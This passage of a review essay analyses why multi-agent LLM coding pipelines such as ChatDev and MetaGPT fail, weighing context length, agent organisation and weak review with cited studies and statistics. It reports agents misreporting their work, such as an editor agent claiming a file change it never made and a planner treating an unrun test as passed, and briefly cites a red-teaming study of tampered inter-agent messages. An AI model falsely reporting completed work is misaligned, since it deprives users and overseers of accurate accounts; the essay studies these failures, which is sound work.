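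Evidence that old and new versions conflict comes mostly from observing conversations between people and models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation*, examined 378 such conversations and used the term "code rollback" for replies that bring back a fault the model had already fixed. They also found replies that break a working feature while adding another, a problem common to all six models they later tested. Confusing old drafts with new ones could cause both problems, but a model may also break a feature because it doesn't understand how the program fits together. The study did not test whether removing the old drafts reduced either problem.

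Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, tracked errors through conversations from 2023 and 2024. The code didn't simply get worse as the conversations grew longer. After five turns, the share of Python conversations with undefined variables had risen from 23.5% to 32.8%, but the share with import errors had fallen from 48.3% to 44.6%. Some of the rise in undefined variables may be harmless, because a model asked for a small change often returns a fragment that relies on variables from an earlier reply.

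### What E2EDev found

For E2EDev, Liu and colleagues took 46 small web applications, such as calculators, form managers and simple games, from popular GitHub projects. In total, they wrote 244 requirements for what the applications had to do and 703 automated tests that click and type as a user would. A requirement counts as met only if all its tests pass.

They used six models in six ways. The plain model received one prompt and returned the code, and GPT Engineer ran the job with a single agent. The other four methods were pipelines. Self-Collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester, while MapCoder's agents recall similar problems, make a plan, write the code and debug it. ChatDev and MetaGPT ran without changes. The average percentage of requirements met was as follows:

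| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Max | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 48.7 | 46.0 | 44.8 | 43.3 | 35.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT Engineer | 53.8 | 50.8 | 42.1 | 49.6 | 42.1 | 24.0 |
| Self-Collaboration | 49.0 | 46.8 | 37.9 | 42.3 | 42.6 | 20.7 |
| MapCoder | 49.6 | 47.7 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 40.6 | 11.9 |
| ChatDev | 44.7 | 42.7 | 33.2 | 43.9 | 43.2 | 11.0 |
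| MetaGPT | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ChatDev did better than the plain model with only two of the six models, and with GPT-4o it cost about 19 cents per project, while the plain model cost less than two. MetaGPT failed almost completely. The tests may exaggerate this somewhat, because they find buttons by identifiers given in the task description, so a working program that uses other identifiers will fail.

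Experts examined 360 of the generated projects, covering ten tasks for each combination of model and method. They sorted the unmet requirements into four groups: "code inconsistency" (missing, empty or conflicting functions), requirements the program left out, requirements it implemented differently from the description ("misaligned"), and features that were mostly right but wrong in a detail.

Code inconsistency, which includes missing files and syntax errors, accounted for 44% of MetaGPT's failures. In over 43% of those cases, the engineer agent had ignored the architect's file structure. Malformed imports and unmatched symbols caused 54% of the syntax errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the engineer both writes code and calls tools, and its instructions about tools are more than ten times as long as those about coding. If they are right, the tool instructions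 outweighed the coding instructions, but they didn't test whether shortening the tool instructions removed the errors.

They also conclude that code is steadier when the coder receives only the requirements for its task and an analysis of the program's parts. MapCoder, by contrast, gives its coder worked examples that often have little to do with the request. For two of the models, the paper's appendix gives counts of the two kinds of failure that matter most here:

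| Method | Inconsistent, GPT-4o-mini | Misaligned, GPT-4o-mini | Inconsistent, Qwen2.5-7B | Misaligned, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
| GPT Engineer | 2 | 13 | 3 | 21 |
| Self-Collaboration | 1 | 12 | 12 | 21 |
| MapCoder | 1 | 3 | 44 | 0 |
| ChatDev | 3 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| MetaGPT | 36 | 0 | 21 | 0 |

With the small Qwen model, MapCoder produced 44 cases of inconsistent code, while the plain model produced 12. With GPT-4o-mini, MapCoder produced only one case. If the irrelevant examples are the cause, they seriously harm only the weaker model's output, much as extra length did in the experiments by Du and colleagues. The methods differ in many other respects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the coder's input.

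The paper's claim that multi-agent frameworks significantly reduce misalignment is harder to accept. It attributes the reduction to the frameworks' analysis of the program's parts, which guides the coder towards what the user specified. The claim rests on results for GPT-4o and the two larger Qwen models. In the counts above, Self-Collaboration does slightly worse than the plain model, and ChatDev does only a little better. MetaGPT's zeros aren't evidence of success either, because when a function is missing or a file doesn't run, the experts record inconsistent code and have no working feature to compare with the description. A method can therefore have few misaligned requirements because its programs fail in a more basic way.

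None of the four groups is for leaked text. Some may be included among the syntax errors, but the paper doesn't count it separately. The longest task description is about nine times as long as the shortest, but the main comparisons are between methods and models, not description lengths. The other experiments on long prompts and conversations don't count leaked text in source files either. Long descriptions and accumulated dialogue may plausibly cause leaks, but the link is unmeasured. A direct test would keep the program the same, vary the length of the description and the amount of agent chatter, and count the files with prose in them.

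### Choosing what the programmer reads

On this view, the remedy is to give the coder less input. In the invented run, the harness could send only the description, the current program and the latest comment. The prompt would shrink from 72,000 tokens to 5,500, and the format rule would again make up 1.1% of it.

Some of the experiments support this. When Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary, GPT-5 often judged the resulting answers to be as good as those written with the full history, or better. Keeping only the last exchange often worked as well. Removing the history completely made the answers much worse. Du and colleagues had a model copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem from that copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the mathematics score of Mistral 7B, another small open model, from 35.5%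 to 66.7%.

Too little context also does harm, as when ChatDev's programmer wasn't told that other agents had chosen Pygame. One E2EDev task is a calculator that must keep only the last operator if the user presses several in a row. Self-Collaboration's plan passed this detail to the coder, and with GPT-4o the program handled it correctly. ChatDev's plan mentioned a function for operator buttons but not the special case. MapCoder's coder received plenty of text, including examples about a to-do list, a weather app and a quiz, but its plan didn't mention the case either. The ChatDev and MapCoder programs both failed the test.

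Liu and colleagues report that details tend to disappear as requirements pass from agent to agent. MetaGPT's product manager, for example, rewrote or compressed the requirements when it should have restated them. They say that ChatDev and MapCoder limit this loss by repeating the original requirements and earlier messages in their prompts, but that ChatDev's coder leaves out many requirements because it never sees a detailed analysis of them. Yet the counts for GPT-4o-mini and the small Qwen model show no missing requirements for ChatDev, so that explanation doesn't hold for every model.

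Repetition makes a prompt longer, so its benefits count against the idea that shorter is always better. When Laban and Hayashi added a final message restating everything the user had said, GPT-4o's average score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. Repeating all earlier information in every message raised it to only 65.3, and both scores were well below the 93.0 the model reached with the complete instruction from the start. The old answers were still in the context, which may be why restating the requirements didn't recover the whole loss. Zhang and colleagues built a system that extracts the user's lasting requirements and checks for likely problems before the model answers. It raised task success by up to 6.67%, though this figure doesn't separate the effect of the reminders from the effect of the check.

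Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models do badly in piecemeal conversations because they misread what the user intends, not because they lack ability. If so, stating the requirements clearly should help more than shortening the transcript.

The results suggest that a coding pipeline should keep the original requirements word for word, along with the current file, and drop old drafts and small talk. It is harder to decide which of the remaining messages to keep. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and blanked one earlier reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, blanking at least one of the replies improved the result. Some of these improvements may have been luck, because each conversation got several tries, and when they reran 60 of the most influential changes twice, only 43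 had the same kind of effect every time. Overall, blanking a reply helped in 31.5% of cases, made no difference in 57.6% and did harm in 10.8%. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on the outcome, so a harness can't solve the problem just by deleting the oldest messages.

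## The view that the fault lies in how the agents are organised

The harness decides what the programmer agent reads by following rules that a person wrote. Those rules also determine which agents exist, what each one passes on and which of them may end a conversation. Some researchers think most failures begin with these rules. They compare a role-playing pipeline to a badly run company, where capable employees do poor work because nobody has decided who is responsible for what or when a job is finished. If they are right, a stronger model in the same arrangement would still fail in many of the same ways, so designers should reorganise the agents.

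Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, make the best-known case for this view. They draw on studies of human organisations in which groups of skilled people failed catastrophically because the organisation's structure was flawed. They conjecture that better models alone won't remove all the failures they found.

### How the failures were catalogued

Cemri and colleagues started with 150 traces from five systems: ChatDev; MetaGPT; HyperAgent, a team of agents that repairs bugs in existing software; a group of agents that operate simulated apps in a test environment called AppWorld; and AG2, a toolkit for building agent conversations, which they used for mathematics. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and six experts each spent over 20 hours reading them. They used grounded theory, a social research method in which the categories come from the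 material rather than from a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They stopped when further traces produced no new kinds of failure.

Three experts then tested whether different people would apply the categories in the same way. They labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, and did this three times. By the end, their average agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by luck. If two people agree on a share p of their judgements, and chance alone would make them agree on a share c, then

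κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters here because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces, so two people who nearly always answer "absent" will often agree. If chance would produce 60% agreement and the two people agree 95% of the time, kappa is (0.95 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.88. The published figure, based on only 15 traces, shows that trained people can recognise the same behaviour, but they could still be wrong about its cause.

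The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven systems. The two added systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus, are general-purpose assistants. A language model did most of the labelling, using the experts' definitions and examples.

The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. The rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks differed. ChatDev, running on GPT-4o, produced a correct program for only a third of the 30 tasks in ProgramDev, a set that includes tic-tac-toe, chess and sudoku. Cemri and colleagues had picked fairly easy programs with plenty of published solutions, so programming difficulty is unlikely to explain so many failures.

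### Fourteen ways to fail

The resulting classification is called MAST, short for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It has 14 failure modes in three categories:

| Category | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| System design | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
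| System design | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
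| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| Checking | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| Checking | Checking wrongly | 9.1% |

Cemri and colleagues describe these percentages as the prevalence of each mode in the 1,642 traces. But they add up to almost exactly 100, and a single run can have several labels, so they make sense only as shares of all the failure labels. The table's 15.7% for repeated steps therefore doesn't mean that about one run in six repeated a step. In 100 ChatDev runs with an open model from the Qwen family, the annotator assigned 293 labels and found repeated steps in 96 of the runs.

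The system-design modes cover quite different events. One MetaGPT run counts as disobeying the task because the request was for a game of chess, but the engineer agent wrote rules only for moving pawns and left a comment where the other pieces' rules should have been. HyperAgent's planner, working on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, repeated an earlier analysis word for word. In another run, HyperAgent found a package missing and switched to a substitute, but later went back to the missing package. In the AG2 example of not knowing when to stop, an assistant explained that a maths problem lacked the information needed to solve it, but its partner kept answering "Continue".

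The most common failure mode in the second category is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions. One HyperAgent team was repairing Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The navigator agent found the cause of the bug and drafted a repair, but sent the planner only the location of the code and an excerpt. The planner then proposed to investigate how to change the code. An agent in AppWorld needed an access token for Spotify and used the account password instead of asking what the token was. In a maths discussion, an agent could see another agent's correct solution, but called the reasoning "mostly correct" and repeated its own wrong answer.

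These modes are hard to tell apart. The navigator in the Pylint run also withheld information, and an annotator could reasonably have chosen that label. Mismatches make up 13.2% of the labels and withholding less than 1%, but because the same failure can fit either label, small differences between the modes' percentages are weak evidence that one mode is more common than another.

The last category concerns checking. A ChatDev chess program, for instance, passed its review although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

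### No mode for leaked text

MAST has no failure mode for leaked text. If main.py opens with "Sure! Here is the finished game.", an annotator could file the run under disobeying the task, because the user asked for a program that works. A mismatch between reasoning and action would also fit if the programmer announced code and then wrote a greeting. If the reviewer missed the sentence, one of the checking modes would apply too. But if a parser put the sentence there, none of the 14 modes fits properly, because they all describe the behaviour of agents, and a parser isn't an agent. The percentages therefore can't show how often chat ends up in source files.

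Counting format errors separately can greatly change the explanation for a system's failures. *MASLab* (2025), which presents a common codebase for testing multi-agent methods, does this in a test of AgentVerse, a system in which a model first recruits a team by listing agents in a prescribed form. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, format errors accounted for 57.4% of the incorrect results on a set of maths problems and 52.9% on a general-knowledge test. In these cases the system gave no final answer, and a reader who saw only the incorrect results might easily have blamed the team's reasoning. The test examined one system with a fairly small model, chosen because its scores were unusual, and the errors had nothing to do with source files.

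### Wordle and the new job descriptions

Cemri and colleagues support their diagnosis with ChatDev's response to a request for Wordle, a game in which players guess a five-letter word that changes daily. ChatDev's program used a fixed list of words. When they asked explicitly for a new random word each day and no fixed word bank, ChatDev again wrote a fixed list, and the program had new errors. They conclude that the fault lies in how the system interprets specifications, not in the wording of the request.

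The second attempt weakens the idea that the user had simply been vague. But it doesn't show whether the fault lies in ChatDev's organisation or in the model, because there is no report of what GPT-4o did with the same request on its own. The request is also slightly awkward, because without a word list the program would need to get its words from an online source or another package.

Cemri and colleagues next tried changing how the agents were organised. In some traces, ChatDev's chief product officer had ended discussions with the chief executive before they had covered all the user's constraints, so the researchers rewrote the job descriptions to let only the senior agent close a conversation. With the same model and user requests, the share of successful programs rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

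The main text credits this gain to better role specifications alone, but the appendix shows that the new prompts changed more than the chain of command. The original prompts told each agent that it shared "a common interest in collaborating" and must write a response that solved the instruction. The new ones state each agent's main responsibility and whom it reports to. The programmer's prompt now says that the agent will write code that meets the customer's specifications. The tester's prompt tells it to check edge cases and not to settle for superficial ones. The experiment therefore changed the chain of command, clarified the programming instructions and made the testing instructions stricter, and any of these changes could have produced the gain.

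The gain is also very uncertain. The test had 32 tasks, so success rose from 8 programs to 11. There were no repeated runs or error bars for ChatDev. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 32 + 0.344 × 0.656 / 32) ≈ 0.114,

or 11.4 points. A 95% interval then runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 32. Both versions faced the same tasks, which could make the comparison more precise, but the paper doesn't list the results task by task. Even in the best case, where three programs improved and none got worse, a useless change would produce three differences in the same direction one time in four.

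Scores also vary by chance in larger tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers selected, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at the setting that makes a model's output least random. If this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 6 points on 32, so a difference of 9.4 points between two single runs would not be surprising.

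On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the new prompts raised ChatDev's score only from 89.6% to 90.3%. A larger change to the workflow added another check before the process could end and gained 15.6 points on the 32 tasks. Cemri and colleagues say that neither change was a substantial improvement and that more thorough redesigns are necessary.

Their experiment with AG2 is better evidence, because they repeated it six times on 200 maths problems. A clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work between a problem solver, a coder and a verifier raised it by 4.6 points with GPT-4o but by less than one with GPT-4, which could be chance. The benefit of a reorganisation can therefore depend on the model, so it isn't always possible to attribute a failure to either the organisation or the model.

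### Conversations that drift

The clearest examples of a conversation doing harm come from a study with only two agents. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) paired a Designer with a Programmer and gave them the task "Write a mathematical game of Fibonacci". The Designer made suggestions, and the Programmer had to reply only in C code. The researchers tested 12 pairings of seven families of open models, running each pairing twice for up to 10,000 turns per conversation.

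In four pairings, the Programmer produced a correct program at the start. Only one of them, two copies of the large DeepSeek-R1 model, kept it to the end. The other three lost it after 3, 21 and 69 turns and never recovered it. Staron (2026), in the blog post *What are you talking about*, writes that these three pairs "talked themselves out of it". The remaining eight pairings never had a correct program.

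The Designer usually started the drift by raising a related topic. Across all the conversations, discussions of binomial coefficients and of C's header files were nearly as common as Fibonacci programs. In two pairings, the agents swapped roles after a few turns. Two copies of Google's Gemma 3 encouraged each other and finished with "Goodbye!" and "Farewell!". Many agents ended up repeating themselves for hundreds or thousands of turns.

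This is close to how chat might get into a file. The Programmer's instructions ruled out comments and explanations, but in some pairings most messages contained no code. The successful DeepSeek-R1 pair's code-free messages were mainly instructions for compiling and running the program. A parser that accepted any message as code would have written them into a source file. The experiment had no such parser, so it shows agents abandoning a required format but doesn't show chat ending up in source files.

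The organisation clearly contributed, because the controller had no rule for stopping once the program worked. When the first answer was correct, later turns could only preserve or spoil it. ChatDev's limit of ten turns would have ended two of the three conversations before they drifted. The token limit may also have contributed. Basu and colleagues set it at 4,096 tokens, which they describe as enough to keep the full message history. If that limit applied to the whole context, thousands of turns could not have fitted, and the original task may have dropped out of it.

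They conclude that performance depends more on role separation and on how well a pair works together than on model size, but their own results cast doubt on this. The only pair that kept a correct program used the largest model in the study, and its agents didn't keep their roles apart. The two pairs with strong role separation and code that always compiled never solved the task. The study also used a single open-ended task, so it can show that drift happens but not how often it would spoil ordinary software projects.

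### Misunderstandings that accumulate

Agents can stay on topic and still lose part of the request. *RTADev* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program for digital stickers that users can resize. The product manager records this requirement correctly, but the project manager later describes the function as adjusting the sticker "to a suitable size", and the programmer fixes the size at 300 by 300 pixels. This matches the description the programmer received, but users can't resize the stickers.

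RTADev is a pipeline designed to stop this. Each time an agent finishes a document or a piece of code, all the earlier agents compare it with their own work. The product manager, for instance, checks whether the code covers every requirement. Any agents that object discuss the problem, and the responsible agent tries again, up to three times.

The researchers tested RTADev on 120 software tasks with 1,195 test cases, using the small model GPT-4o-mini for every system. RTADev implemented 63.8% of the required functions, compared with 41.0% for ChatDev and 34.7% for MetaGPT. Since the model was the same, the way each system was set up around it made a difference. RTADev also used about 71,000 tokens per task, against 39,000 for ChatDev, so some of the gain could come from more attempts. The comparison doesn't include a version of ChatDev allowed the same number of tokens.

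An experiment on 60 of the tasks shows which checks mattered:

| Checks in use | Required functions implemented |
|---|---|
| None | 40.8% |
| All except the check on the code | 49.1% |
| All except the check on the project plan | 55.6% |
| All except the check on the architecture | 60.7% |
| All | 71.7% |

Checking the early documents helps, as one would expect if misunderstandings accumulate. But removing the check on the finished code causes the largest loss, and that check's benefit could come from better testing as easily as from better communication. The researchers add that some misunderstandings remained, perhaps because the model reasoned poorly, and that a stronger model might reduce them.

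The way a team is organised also affects how much one faulty agent harms its performance. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in each team unreliable and measured the drop in performance on four kinds of task. Scores fell by 23.7% in linear teams such as MetaGPT, where each agent hands its work to the next, by 10.5% in teams whose agents all talked to each other as equals, and by 5.5% in teams with a senior agent above several others. The three structures ranked in the same order with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

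That result supports the organisational view, though the study tested only two systems with each structure. In the linear teams, the faulty agent was the only one writing the code or solution. In the teams with a senior agent, others were working on the same problem, so a second answer was available. Duplicate work may therefore explain much of the difference that the study attributes to hierarchy. Fixed steps can also provide some protection. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that ChatDev's set goal and output for each phase limited the harm from tampered messages sent to some roles.

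### From a helpful change to a cause

These experiments show that designers can change a system's results without changing its model. Cemri and colleagues also argue that many failures arise more from organisational design and coordination than from the limits of individual agents. The improvements alone don't establish this, because clearer job descriptions may help a model that is bad at following vague ones.

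The structure of MAST can make the conclusion look stronger than it is. Cemri and colleagues say they concentrated on failures that better design, coordination or checking might reduce. They also accept that an agent may disobey its task because of the workflow, the user's prompt or the model, but they class the failure as "system design" whatever the cause. In their test of MetaGPT with two different models, GPT-4o had 39% fewer failures in that category than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

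Other researchers have nevertheless read the categories as causes. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, cite the work as showing that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination rather than from the model's limitations. That figure matches the sum of the first two categories in an earlier version of the percentages (41.77% and 36.94%). It is a count of labels, and no experiment supports the division of causes between organisation and model.

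Many of the labelled behaviours also occur in runs that succeed. In the 30 original ChatDev runs, annotators found repeated steps in 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures. MetaGPT disobeyed the task in 33.3% of successful runs and 16.7% of failed ones. Cemri and colleagues suggest that some modes are more "fatal", such as not recognising when to stop, which appeared only in failed runs. But for ChatDev, this mode appeared in just two runs, 10% of the apparently 20 that failed.

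Repairing a failed run may not identify the cause of the failure either. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, took failed runs, edited a message or plan at a suspected point and let the agents continue from there. They found that several different edits could each rescue the same task. In one trace, a supervising agent told a web-browsing agent to click on something that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. A clearer instruction might have prevented the error, and so might a browsing agent that reported missing buttons. A successful repair to one agent therefore doesn't show that the other was blameless.

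Reorganising agents often gives them more information as well. An extra reviewer brings another prompt and another reading of the requirements, and usually lengthens the transcript. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to isolate the effect of organisation by testing five ways of coordinating agents with the same model, tools and prompt template. The agents forecast the outcomes of 100 real events. Some arrangements appeared to do better, but no pairwise difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only 100 events, the study may have missed real differences, and forecasting is very different from programming.

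The most direct test of organisation is *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers studied debates in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They used the same questions to compare arrangements that differed in one respect. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on the failure rate. A hierarchy made agents switch back and forth between answers less often, but neither it nor increasing the team from three agents to seven reduced failures overall. Letting agents look up evidence cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts.

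Pitre and colleagues also found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. Mistakes in reasoning were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Failures to correct a mistake appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a group that ends with the wrong answer has by definition left a mistake uncorrected.

These results suggest that job titles and reporting lines do little by themselves, at least in a debate where every agent works on the same question. A software pipeline, however, divides the work, and its role descriptions contain practical instructions. When ChatDev's builders removed the role descriptions, the quality score fell, but the agents had lost those instructions along with their job titles. To test whether the roles themselves matter, an experimenter would have to keep the instructions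 and remove only the job titles and reporting lines.

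## The view that the fault lies in weak review and testing

The failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied had no more reasoning mistakes than the successful ones, but the mistakes went uncorrected more often. The same may be true of software, since human programmers also make mistakes regularly and rely on review and testing to find them before release. On this view, a programmer agent will sometimes write a chess program whose rook jumps over other pieces, or leave a line of chat in a file, and the real failure is that the reviewer and tester miss the mistake. Designers should therefore concentrate on the verifier, meaning any agent or step in the pipeline that judges whether the work is correct.

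Weak review and testing would explain why faults reach the user, but not how they arise. A designer who accepts this view doesn't need to know how agents' chat gets into source files, because a good check would stop it however it got there.

### What the reviewer and tester get to see

ChatDev's reviewer only reads the code. In practice, its tester only explains error reports from the harness, so it has nothing to work on when a faulty program runs without crashing. The tester's job description is broader and includes using the software as intended and designing and running manual and automated tests.

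Cemri and colleagues found similarly shallow checks in their traces. The prompts asked for thorough verification, but many verifiers only checked whether the code compiled or still contained TODO comments, which mark unfinished work. In one run, ChatDev wrote a chess program that compiled and went through the review steps, although no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. The program was unplayable because of bugs that appeared only in use. Compiling shows that code follows the grammar of its programming language, but a chess program can compile and still allow illegal moves.

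MetaGPT's agents did write tests for their chess program, which has rules only for pawns. Five of the tests put a piece on the board, make a legal move, such as a knight from b1 to c3 or a rook from a1 to a4, and check that the program accepts it. None includes an illegal move, so a program that accepted every move would pass all five. The pawn code is also faulty. It numbers the rows from 0 to 7 and has White's pawns start on row 6 and move towards row 7, so their opening two-square move would end on a row that doesn't exist. The comment in place of the other pieces' rules reads "Add more piece logic here", which a search for "TODO" would miss.

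Agents also accept reports of work that no agent has done. In a HyperAgent run, the agent that runs code said its output was only an example, but the planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test as passed. In another run, the editor agent reported a file change it hadn't made, and a different agent exposed the error by running a test script.

A poor check does no damage when the code is already correct. Annotators found incorrect verification in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones.

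### A loop that ends only with approval

In the best-known attempt to improve checking in ChatDev, Cemri and colleagues changed its workflow. The pipeline normally goes through its steps once and stops. Their version returns to earlier steps until the chief technology officer agent confirms that the programmer has dealt with all the reviews, or until it reaches a maximum number of rounds. They describe this as a check against the overall goal of the task.

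They tried the loop on 32 requests, ranging from a two-player chess game to a body mass index calculator. The number of successful programs rose from 8 (25.0%) to 13 (40.6%). Rewriting the job descriptions had produced 11. On HumanEval, the loop raised the score from 89.6% to 91.5%.

Five more programs succeeded, which is encouraging but could still be luck, and 19 of the 32 still failed. Even if none of the other programs got worse, a change with no real effect would move all five in the same direction one time in sixteen. The loop also gives the programmer more attempts, and there was no comparison with a version that allowed as many rounds without the final approval. The officer is another language model reading messages, and the description of the change includes no step in which it plays the game.

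### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests on a much larger scale what happens when nobody catches an agent's mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta divided the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request asks for the next stretch of the developers' changes. Ten coding agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each worked through every chain alone eight times. For each request, the agent starts a new conversation with a description of the task and the code left by the previous request. It submits its work when it considers the task finished. Hidden tests then grade the code, but the agent never learns the result.

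On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time and 51% of chains. Simple arithmetic predicts a large drop. If each of 20 independent steps succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

An agent with this success rate makes one mistake in every 20 requests on average, and a perfect chain allows none.

The benchmark's result is higher than 36% partly because its main measure counts a chain as complete if the code passes all the hidden tests after the last request. An agent can fail the fifth request, repair the damage during the ninth and still get full credit. The result is also higher because mistakes cluster in some chains, which leaves more of the others free of them. On the first attempt, 16% of chains were completed by all ten agents and another 16% by none.

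| What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|
| A single request | 95% on average |
| A request inside a chain | 66–84%, depending on the agent |
| A chain, judged by the final code | 51% on average |
| A chain with no failure at any step | 39% on average |

The figure for requests inside a chain is low because a request stays incomplete while an earlier request's tests are still failing, so one mistake can count several times. Cuadron and Gupta put the failure rate per request at 3–6%, and it doesn't fall as the chain goes on. At that rate, 29% to 54% of 20-request chains would have no failures, close to the agents' actual range of 27.5% to 55.8%.

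The 95% figure is probably a little high. It matches the agents' average in an experiment that started from the developers' code, but that experiment used only points in a chain that an agent had also reached with its own earlier work correct. Depending on the agent, 40 to 64 of the 140 projects had no such point, and these were presumably the hardest. Some hidden tests were also unfair. Cuadron and Gupta examined 4,787 failed requests, and a model that reran the doubtful ones attributed 795 failures to tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it.

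Unnoticed mistakes also make later requests harder. Agents failed about twice as often when the code they started from was already broken. Some of those requests were difficult anyway, so Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code. The models failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often, although the difference for one model could be due to chance.

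The most common first failure in a chain was breaking something that had worked. For example, GPT-5.6 had to make several decorators (a Python feature for wrapping functions) work together. Because the project's history showed that the decorators were new, it concluded that there was no existing behaviour to preserve. But it had written them for an earlier request, in a conversation it no longer had, and its redesign broke two of that request's tests.

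### Reviewers who share the author's mistakes

A reviewer agent is supposed to catch such errors. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 pieces of finished work, half of them wrong. Every wrong implementation had a correct counterpart, written by the same model for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests, and they didn't know which model had written the work. They judged correctly 53% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

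| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted most of the code they reviewed. The three GPT models rejected more of the wrong code, but they also rejected about half of the correct code, so a pipeline that relied on them would have the programmer trying to fix code that already worked.

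The GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models', without being told which were their own. This is the best evidence that a reviewer can share the programmer's assumptions. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, one model usually plays every role, so the reviewer is likely to misread a request in the same way as the programmer.

Having models write tests doesn't solve the problem. When four models wrote tests from a description alone, the developers' correct code passed only 30–56% of their test suites. The suites caught between 13% and 84% of wrong implementations, depending on the model, though these estimates come from only 7 to 20 projects per model.

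The review experiment was harder than everyday reviewing because its wrong implementations came from agents that had already tested their work and judged it finished, so most of the obvious faults were gone. A reviewer should be better at catching an empty function or a greeting at the top of a file. Some of the code counted as wrong may also have followed the description but failed an unfair hidden test, which no reviewer could have foreseen.

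### A message from outside

Agents can do better when they get a reliable verdict. Cuadron and Gupta repeated the chains, but after each failed request they told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten agents and was statistically clear for seven. But the repairs also increased by 3 to 9 points the share of chains in which a working test broke.

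In a related experiment with five models, a successful repair seemed to remove the handicap for the next request. Agents failed that request 3–12% of the time after a successful repair, depending on the model, and 23–31% of the time after a failed one. The repair may not account for all of that difference, because mistakes that are easy to repair may also be followed by easier requests. Starting a new conversation on the broken code, without saying that anything was wrong, didn't help.

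For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without details. When the harness mistakenly rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most two points.

Cuadron and Gupta tested single agents, so their results apply to teams only by inference. They argue that multi-agent systems are "especially exposed" because agents in a team depend on each other's reviews. The review experiment supports this, since a model judging finished code is much like ChatDev's reviewer. The chain results are less directly relevant because, although ChatDev also passes the same files through successive steps, those steps revise one small program rather than add 20 features to an existing project. A role-playing pipeline also rarely has trustworthy tests for a program that nobody has written before, so it would need another way to check the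 program, such as having a person try it.

### Building on an agent's code

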